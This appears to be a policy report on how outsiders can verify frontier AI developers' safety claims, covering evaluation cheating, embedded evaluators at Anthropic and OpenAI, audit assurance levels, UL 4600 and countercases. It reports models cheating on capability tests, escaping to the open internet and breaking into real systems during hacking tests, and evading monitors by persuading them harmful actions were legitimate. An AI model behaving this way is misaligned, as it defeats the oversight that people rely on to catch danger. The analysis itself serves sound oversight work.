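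A low rate applies only to the scenarios tested. It also reflects how models behave on set tasks, and an adversary who keeps trying may do much better. On a separate benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4 per cent of single attempts and Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7 per cent. If attempts were independent, an adversary who made 50 would have about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95 per cent chance against Neon. Attempts on one model are not really independent, but Eastmoney reports that Gray Swan's team found that protection weakened under sustained pressure.

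Training on the scenarios would invalidate the comparison. Suppose two models each cheat in half of all tasks, and one developer trains its model on the 25 scenarios until it cheats in only 1 per cent of them. The table would show a difference of 49 percentage points, but customers might notice none. If every developer did this, all the scores would be low and the ranking would be meaningless. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

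Models can also spoil a fixed test without any such training. NIST, the American standards agency, found agents that solved tasks by using information they would not have had in the situation the test was meant to imitate. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of ability. Cheating inflates scores, as leaked answers do. An inflated score would be most dangerous when used to claim that a model is good at protective work, such as spotting malicious code.

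Gray Swan builds its fixed benchmarks from attacks that adaptive testers found in its competitions. It can therefore replace old items as developers learn to pass them, but the benchmarks will always lag somewhat behind the best attackers.

### How a developer can weaken the test

Time is the easiest thing for a developer to restrict. A careless developer may bring in the testers a week before release because nobody booked them earlier, and a deceptive one can do so on purpose and give the same excuse. If a safeguard takes 20 hours on average to defeat, cutting the testing from 60 hours to 10 raises the chance of a clean report from 5 to 61 per cent. Even a cooperative developer sets limits. After four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, Anthropic agreed to give the evaluator METR eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. That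 is generous compared with a few days, but METR can extend the investigation only if Anthropic agrees.

Access determines which dangers testers can find. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning and run them with the hacking safeguards off. With only the finished product, they might have concluded that a model was harmless when its safeguards were blocking it. The difference matters if someone steals the model or finds a way round the safeguards. Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, including trade secrets and security, so a refusal does not prove they have something to hide.

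The choice of version can matter as much as the choice of company. Google DeepMind's models in the table cheated in 8 to 63 per cent of runs, so a buyer would learn very little from a statement that testers examined "Gemini". Timing matters too, because a single model can change after it is tested. AISI has tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Testing before release is useful because it can reveal faults while the developer can still fix them. But a careless developer might continue training after such a test without repeating it, and a deceptive one might submit its best-behaved snapshot.

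Honest testing can still mislead if the developer controls what is published. A developer that hires several teams can publish only the report that found nothing, just as it can show only the best of several private test runs. AISI, a government body, disclosed the July incident itself, and Gray Swan says it publishes every result. A contractor that needs the developer's permission to publish, and hopes to be hired again, is less free to disclose what it finds. A careless developer may also suppress a bad report unintentionally, by filing it where nobody responsible for the release will read it.

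## Who can check the answers, with what access and at what cost

An outsider with the right to search a developer's files could find a bad report that nobody responsible for the release had read. How much more access the outsider needs depends on whether the developer has answered a fixed list of questions or written a safety case.

### Checking an answer and checking a claim

Some list answers take minutes to check. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company earns a point by disclosing the name of the program that collects web pages for its training data and how website owners can block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* supports OpenAI's point by quoting a document the company had published, which anyone can look up.

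Checking other answers requires a second source. The non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies about whether they had commissioned outside tests before a release, how long the testers had access and on what terms the testers could publish. OpenAI answered yes for its model o3 and named five testers, whom a reader could ask to confirm the answer: the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

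A one-word answer is harder to check. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation answered "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports to help identify risks. An auditor would have to ask which reports the organisation used, then look for a decision that one of those reports had changed.

Checking a claim in a safety case takes far more work than checking an answer to a fixed question. The table compares an answer and a claim about the same danger, a model that helps a beginner hack into a company's network. The entries are rough estimates.

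| What the checker needs | Answer: "An outside team tested the model for hacking in May" | Claim: "The model gives a beginner no serious help with hacking" |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The contract and the team's report | The exercises, the records of every run and the scores of people working without the model |
| Access to the model | None | Enough to repeat the exercises with better prompts and tools |
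| Interviews | A call to the testing team | The staff who chose the exercises and those who ran them |
| Expertise | Very little | Hacking, and getting the best performance out of a model |
| Time | A day or less | Weeks or months |

Recent reviews support the last estimate. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible for known weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new ones.

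A larger review is under way at OpenAI. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside the company for four months to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against the company's intentions. That is 24 person-months, or about six per claim. If checking one list answer took a day, the same effort would cover all 63 of ALTAI's questions for eight developers. Many of those questions would take longer than a day, so this comparison understates the work of checking the list.

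The volume of material is another obstacle. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 years of full-time work.

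The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is only moderately reassuring, since a search that catches half of all such cases would find all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time. METR's involvement helped before its staff read anything, because preparing the files for them led Anthropic to notice its own mistake, but a deceptive developer would have known which files to leave out.

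### Comparing one developer with another

If answers to a shared question show that one company gave outside testers three days and another gave them six weeks, even a buyer who knows nothing about testing can see the difference.

Safety arguments are much harder to compare because each company divides up the problem in its own way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: training did not encourage models to subvert the company's control, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

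Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment cover similar ground in a different order. The closest match to OpenAI's first claim is sub-claim 3.3, that Anthropic's training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment across a wide range of situations. OpenAI's claim is about what training encouraged rather than what it produced, so even if both claims are true, a buyer cannot tell from them which company's models are safer.

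A single company's reports can also be hard to compare over time. Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low in February 2026 and low in August. It also changed its threshold for automated AI research between the two reports, so a reader cannot tell from the wording how much the danger had grown. Answers to question lists can become hard to compare too, as when the OECD replaced its questionnaire in 2026. A list's maintainers can reduce this problem by keeping some questions the same from year to year.

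An outsider can also make the comparison by examining several companies in the same way. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start to operate outside the companies' control. The companies gave METR access to models and non-public information, and METR designed the exercise to be repeatable. All four had agreed to take part, but a company with something to hide could decline.

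### What METR found in October 2026

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report illustrates what a skilled reader can learn from a developer's own argument. The three reviewers worked only from the internal version, which contained passages that the public version left out. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but did neither. Its comments led METR to make small wording changes and improve the method of an experiment it had run, but METR didn't change any of its conclusions.

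The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reason matters for the next model because safeguards that work on one model may also work on a slightly stronger one, while a lack of capability offers no protection once the company trains a model that can cause such harm.

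They were much less satisfied with the argument, which they called far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been high.

One of METR's main objections was to the evidence for Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to 春夏冬, METR found Anthropic's tests of these capabilities inadequate because they missed some ways of evading monitoring, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models have since done this in real incidents. Some incidents also involved severe, previously unknown misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. METR thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's whole case for expecting few such incidents.

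The withheld passages included examples of worrying behaviour by earlier models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that the risk was higher for two of the pathways to catastrophe, both involving sabotage of safety research. An equally skilled reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the passages, but METR recommended publishing four of the redacted items.

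METR also recommended that Anthropic red-team its monitoring system from end to end and add to its list of threats a pathway in which AI undermines the company's own safety decisions. Anthropic had claimed that the list was sufficient, so here a reviewer raised a hazard that the developer had left out.

METR's review is better evidence about whether Anthropic was careless than about whether it was deceptive. METR could spot a weak test or a missing pathway by reading closely, but it would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had invented an example or left a damaging one out of the internal report as well.

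### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, received written answers and interviewed key staff. This was broader access than it had for the October 2026 review. In March 2026, METR published two versions of its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had revised the report between 11 February and 3 March (METR, 2026). Reviewers may therefore have to repeat their work each time a developer changes its argument.

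In May 2026 METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to the review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff because Opus 4.6 had reached the top scores on most of the company's autonomy tests. The staff judged whether the model could easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

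METR thought the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 staff had answered no, by a standard calculation up to 17 per cent of similar staff could disagree. METR added that Anthropic had not considered whether AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

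Judging by Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. A buyer who read only METR's conclusion would not have learned that Anthropic's safety case had failed to establish it.

By November METR had much better access. It saw a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for this danger.

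Readers saw less of the evidence than METR did. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's choice among them. Giving a reviewer more access can therefore make a review more reliable while leaving everyone else less able to check it.

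### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design, though Anthropic may share design information if it is especially relevant to a risk. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment. METR keeps the team separate from its other staff because it also works with Anthropic's competitors.

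Anthropic cannot block what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can disclose how much access it had. 春夏冬 points out that outsiders therefore depend on the evaluator to tell them if something important is missing.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR's team, which has the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see for a narrow investigation and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and need no approval to publish, and if Anthropic demands a redaction, they can say publicly whether they think it was justified. The highest level gives much wider access than the middle one, with about the same publication rights.

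In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The programme OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

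Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the limits on outside checking. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models, read the models' full reasoning and see selected tests, old transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

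Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them, but customers and regulators may not.

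Under a different restriction, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. It also means that a false confirmation would give a prosecutor a specific statement to disprove. But it allows a deceptive developer to keep an honest employee's warning out of the report by refusing to confirm it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

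METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, which makes it harder for OpenAI to steer the inquiry away from a problem, although OpenAI chose the training run.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to inform OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even after refusing once.

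Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source of funding exists yet.

### How much assurance an audit gives

These arrangements differ so much that a buyer learns very little from the word "audit" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

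At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-1 matches best practice in AI as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions.

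Only AAL-4, the highest level, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. So a company that meets the near-term goal could still deceive its auditors about something important.

METR's team at Anthropic may be closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because it can observe training and safeguards directly. The October review was more limited, because it relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. Neither the team nor the review could have ruled out a determined fraud.

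Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and they want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Because models change quickly, an audit should state the assumptions behind its conclusions and expire when these no longer hold. A body modelled on the regulator of American financial auditors would supervise the AI auditors. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would presumably do some of this work, so they have some self-interest in supporting audits. That makes their admission that the highest levels are out of reach more persuasive.

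### Whether reviewers can judge an argument

Access does not help a reviewer who cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. The two people who looked for fallacies in the air traffic safety cases rarely noticed the same ones. More recently, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models judge research by having them choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans.

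A model that guessed would match 50 per cent on average, and it would do at least as well as the best model about 4 per cent of the time. If the researchers tried several models, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is higher. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and one below it. Models that are better at mathematics and programming are apparently not yet better at this kind of judgement.

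Human judgement was better but still often differed from the experts'. If three people each agree with the experts 77 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote will agree about 87 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, three models at 60 per cent would reach only about 65 per cent, and their mistakes are probably not independent. These figures measure agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong. Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from checking a safety case, where a reviewer can ask for evidence.

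Practitioners who review safety cases seem to rely on judgement too. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The most common methods were review by colleagues, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Interviewees were worried about numerical methods and preferred these. Their use of checklists suggests that a fixed list can help reviewers judge an argument even if developers do not have to answer one.

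Language models may be more useful for finding objections than for weighing them. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues asked language models to suggest objections, known as defeaters, to the safety arguments for two systems. The models found some that experts had already identified and some plausible new ones. An assessor could use such suggestions to choose questions for the developer, then have a person judge whether the answers are good enough.

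Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude. Claude may well spot a gap in the reasoning, but the report concerns whether Anthropic's models are misaligned. If they are, a favourable review from one of them is very weak evidence. The same problem affects the search of 9.2 million transcripts, in which Claude looked for misconduct by other versions of itself. An outside assessor could use a different company's model, or plant known cases of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the reviewing model finds.

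### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside checks are about to become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

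The minimum standards are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. They will cover internal controls, which are a company's own procedures for preventing and catching mistakes. Auditors could check many of these procedures as they would answers on a fixed list, for example by confirming that someone approved a release and signed a form. Such checks would make the six companies easier to compare, but would not require an auditor to decide whether a company's argument for releasing a model was sound. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

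The announced deadlines do not settle what the auditors may see, what they may publish or who can overrule them. According to 春夏冬, the industry had no common standard on these points in October, and each company negotiated its own contracts with evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If that interpretation is accepted, a company could meet its commitments with a six-week visit whose scope it had helped choose.

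## Putting required questions and an opposing author into a safety case

A developer that helps choose the scope of an outside review can steer the reviewers away from a danger it left out of its safety case. A regulator can limit this freedom by requiring every safety case to cover a fixed list of topics. It can also have someone who did not write the safety case argue that the model is dangerous.

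### A safety case that has to answer a list

UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. The American standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published it in April 2020, two years after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. It requires the developer to write a safety case, but most of its nearly 300 pages list what the safety case must consider. "We're standardizing the safety case," Phil Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

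Each clause states a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" such as hazards, driving conditions and common mistakes. The prompts come in four grades, from mandatory to recommended. Examples include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road. According to UL (2023), the developer has to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to build a car that copes with all of them.

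UL 4600 requires a developer that excludes an operating condition, such as snow for a driverless taxi, to argue that the exclusion is itself safe. In UL's example, unforecast snow starts to fall during a trip. The developer argues that the car can still stop in its lane. Because a car stopped in a traffic lane is also dangerous, the developer must also give evidence that snow is rare enough in that area for the extra risk to be acceptable. An assessor could test whether the car can stop in its lane on a snowy test track and use weather records to check how often it snows.

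The same rule would help with the developer that left attacks on employees' passwords out of its safety case. If a prompt named those attacks, the developer would have to test for them or exclude them. If it excluded them by preventing the model from sending email, it would have to explain what happens when a customer copies the model's text into an email program.

In the detection model, the careless developer thought of the danger 40 per cent of the time, and an outsider's list covered it 60 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, a safety case with required prompts would cover the danger 76 per cent of the time. The chance of detection would rise from 14 to 27 per cent for the careless developer, but only from 60 to 64 per cent for the careful one. The real gain is probably smaller, because whoever wrote the list may also have missed a danger new enough to surprise the developer.

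Even 27 per cent is less than the 34 per cent for the question list alone, because a reviewer is less likely to notice a bad answer in the middle of a long argument. An index showing where the safety case addresses each prompt would recover some of this loss.

Prompts do not guarantee good answers. The Nimrod's safety case listed the fatal hazard, but nobody assessed it properly. UL 4600 also has no pass mark and no benchmarks for road tests, according to The Robot Report. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the author of the safety case has to define what "safe" means. The standard does strongly recommend adding all the risks together, which makes it harder for a developer to judge twenty risks tolerable individually when their total is intolerable.

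The checks on the answers are fairly weak. An independent assessor has to sign off the safety case, but may be an employee of the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, according to an unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* by one of the standard's main contributors. Experts from the development team do the deeper technical assessment themselves. The developer need not show the safety case to anyone outside, and there is no public certificate, so Koopman said that only "the people in the room" know when the assessor signs off.

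UL 4600 therefore mainly helps developers avoid forgetting dangers. A deceptive developer has to lie about a listed danger instead of omitting it, but outsiders may never see the document that contains the lie. A regulator that used UL 4600's prompts for frontier models would also need the right to read the answers.

### A form and an argument in European law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses both approaches but in separate documents. Its Model Documentation Form is a fixed question list. Its Safety and Security Model Report is close to a safety case, because the developer has to justify its decision to accept the risk.

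| | Model Documentation Form | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | General-purpose models | Only those advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" |
| What the developer provides | Facts such as the model's size, its intended uses, the sources of its training data and the energy used in training | An assessment of the risks, the safeguards, and reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |
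| Who receives it | Regulators on request, and in part the companies that build products on the model | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What a checker has to do | Compare each entry with the developer's records | Judge whether the argument is sound |

The form does little to help find dangers, but it could help a regulator check the Model Report. If the developer states on the form that customers can build the model into products that browse the web, but the Model Report covers only the model without a browser, the two documents will not match. A deceptive developer that wanted to narrow the scope of its argument would also have to falsify the form.

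The Code also fixes some of the report's contents by requiring every developer of an advanced model to consider the same four kinds of risk. This requirement works like UL's mandatory prompts. OpenAI's governance framework covers these four risks, and in it OpenAI admitted that it was in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation and that most of its tiers for loss of control were exploratory. A company that chose its own topics could have left out both, and readers would not have learned that its methods for them were immature.

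The framework also commits OpenAI to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which amounts to listing some defeaters in advance. For example, if a company accepts a risk because the model cannot use a web browser, the justification no longer holds once someone gives it one. A regulator could turn each of these conditions into a yes-or-no question and ask it every month.

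Developers still largely choose the level of acceptable risk, as they do under UL 4600. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Another company could set different limits and write an equally well-argued report, so a buyer comparing the two reports' conclusions would also have to compare their limits.

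Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding. They have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, therefore, the Commission had been able to punish a false form or an evasive report for only a few months, and could not yet do so for every model in use.

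### When should an argument become a rule?

After reading many good arguments about hacking, a regulator may want to turn the best one into a requirement. For example, it could forbid developers from releasing a model without safeguards if the model solves more than a fifth of a certain set of exercises. Joshua Clymer and his co-authors proposed in 2024 that regulators turn safety arguments into hard standards in this way. An inspector can check such a standard quickly, and a developer cannot argue that a model over the threshold meets it.

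Feakins and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of a safety case. Hard standards are rigid, whereas a safety case is supposed to fit one system in one context and change with it. Once an argument hardens into a standard, an industry that follows it has returned to detailed rules, with the drawbacks Cullen found in them.

Feakins and colleagues also want industry standards for particular hazards, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Their example is safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how much a safeguard has to reduce a risk. The car industry has its own version, in which a more dangerous failure requires a higher level. The standard sets how strong the protection must be, but the developer chooses the method and still has to argue that its design reaches the required level.

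UL 4600 instead fixes the topics and leaves the method and the strength of protection to the developer. It probably goes out of date more slowly as a result, since snow will still be a hazard when today's sensors are obsolete. UL still published new editions in 2022 and 2023. UL lets developers keep using an older edition for a reasonable period, because frequent changes would force them to keep rewriting their safety cases. A list for frontier models would need faster revision, since a new model can misbehave in a way that nobody was testing for, as Mythos 5 did.

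Jonas Schuett and colleagues made the best-known case for changing the mix of principles and rules over time in their 2024 paper *From Principles to Rules*. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities using a certain protocol. Schuett and colleagues weigh the two much as Cullen did, and add that principles suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour to require, although they are more expensive to enforce. The paper recommends starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. It suggests that the requirements should probably become more like rules over time.

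Schuett and colleagues say this advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The first two assumptions seem right. The third is true of a careful developer, but a deceptive one would use its superior knowledge to interpret the principle in whatever way suited it best. It would also have the most freedom in the early years, when the regulator is least able to notice. A regulator that starts with principles could limit the damage by immediately adopting a few rules that require little expertise, such as a duty to report every test run.

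For the rest, a sensible time to write a rule is when an incident has shown that a danger is real and someone has a reliable test for it. AISI did something similar when it turned the attack by Mythos 5 into 100 standard scenarios. Once a test is required, developers will train for it, so the regulator would need to keep some test items secret or choose them at random.

### An author who argues the opposite

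Both prompts and rules depend on somebody anticipating the danger, whereas an opponent can look for whatever is wrong with a particular safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) built this search into the method that Barrett and colleagues later applied to the cyber template. Developers have to look systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong. They must record each one and either show that it is mistaken or change the system or the argument. Some doubts will remain, but developers have to know about them and consciously accept them.

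Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways evidence can fail to support a claim. The evidence may be too weak or not relevant enough, or other evidence may contradict the claim. In their example of the first, engineers use a program to judge test results, but they validated that program on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, the validation doesn't show whether the program judges results correctly against the new ones. A frontier developer would have the same problem if it had tested its monitoring only on last year's model.

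To weigh a piece of evidence, the authors have to ask how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby mention is:

weight = [P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)] / [P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)]

The result is 1 for evidence that could appear only if the claim were true, and 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In the earlier example of a developer-designed test, safe models always passed and unsafe ones passed 21 per cent of the time, so a pass has a weight of about 0.65. If the developer runs the test five times and shows the best result, unsafe models pass 69 per cent of the time and the weight drops to about 0.18. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact figures.

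Asking the same question also improves the wording of claims. "The system passed 1,000 tests" is a weak claim because almost any system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures. Bloomfield and Rushby would replace it with a claim that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and that there were no other failures. With that wording, an honest developer that had counted only its successes would notice the mistake, and a deceptive one would have to lie to publish only its best run.

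They also suggest a countercase, which is a safety case for the opposite conclusion. For the hacking example, its top claim would be that the model does give a beginner serious help. A different team could write it, since people with another viewpoint may think of defeaters that the original team would miss. The opponents' task is easier in one respect, because they need only one strong defeater to establish their claim, while the defenders have to answer every defeater.

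A countercase should help most against confirmation bias and honest oversights. When Greenwell and colleagues had two people look for fallacies in an air traffic safety case, the second reader nearly doubled the number found. A countercase is less useful if the developer has hidden something. Opponents who see only the published evidence cannot cite a hidden test result, though they can point out that it is missing. They can do much better if they can run their own tests. For example, if 21 per cent of unsafe models pass the developer's test and the opponents' test independently catches half of those, only about 10 per cent would get through.

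Adding an opposing author produces more false alarms. If a safety case has 50 sound claims, and opponents have a 5 per cent chance of raising a plausible but mistaken objection to each, the chance of at least one such objection is 92 per cent. A regulator that treated every objection as fatal would approve almost nothing, so it still needs a judge who can tell which objections matter. A completely independent countercase may also have so little in common with the original that its objections are irrelevant. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated how useful countercases were.

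### The dispute over risk cases

Clymer and his co-authors proposed a similar document, the "risk case", which argues that a system is too dangerous. A regulator would review it alongside the safety case, much as a judge hears from both sides in a trial. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts for governments, repeated the recommendation.

Feakins and colleagues respond that the safety industry has already considered risk cases and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. They add that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that Clymer's paper discusses risk cases only briefly.

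These are good reasons not to treat risk cases as an established method, but they do not settle whether a second document would help. A risk case used alone could shift the burden of proof, because a product might go on sale whenever nobody had shown that it was dangerous. If the developer still has to write a convincing safety case, a weak risk case does not excuse a weak safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something very close to this combination, and their work comes from the engineering tradition that Feakins and colleagues defend.

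Who would write the risk case matters more. A developer's own staff know where to look for problems but may not want to look hard, while outsiders are more willing but have less access. A rival company might have the skill and the motive, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate, and few developers would let it see their tests.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has chosen its own staff. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that the company should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

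The timing partly answers the complaint that AI developers start their safety cases too late. A company that writes one before or during training can still change the training. By then, however, the model has usually absorbed a vast amount of text, so it may be too late to leave out material about hacking.

The safety case has to cover three layers of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

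- Alignment training, meaning the steps that keep a model from learning bad behaviour. People and programs review the training data, and AI agents look for faulty exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
- Containment, meaning the barriers around the computers on which the model runs. Red-teamers attack these continually to find weaknesses.
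- Real-time monitoring, which should catch nearly all misconduct of known kinds. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the training run stops automatically.

These layers work like prompts. For example, a training team that had never thought about containment would find a required heading for it. But OpenAI wrote the list for itself and can change it, whereas UL 4600 was approved by a panel of 31 experts from many organisations.

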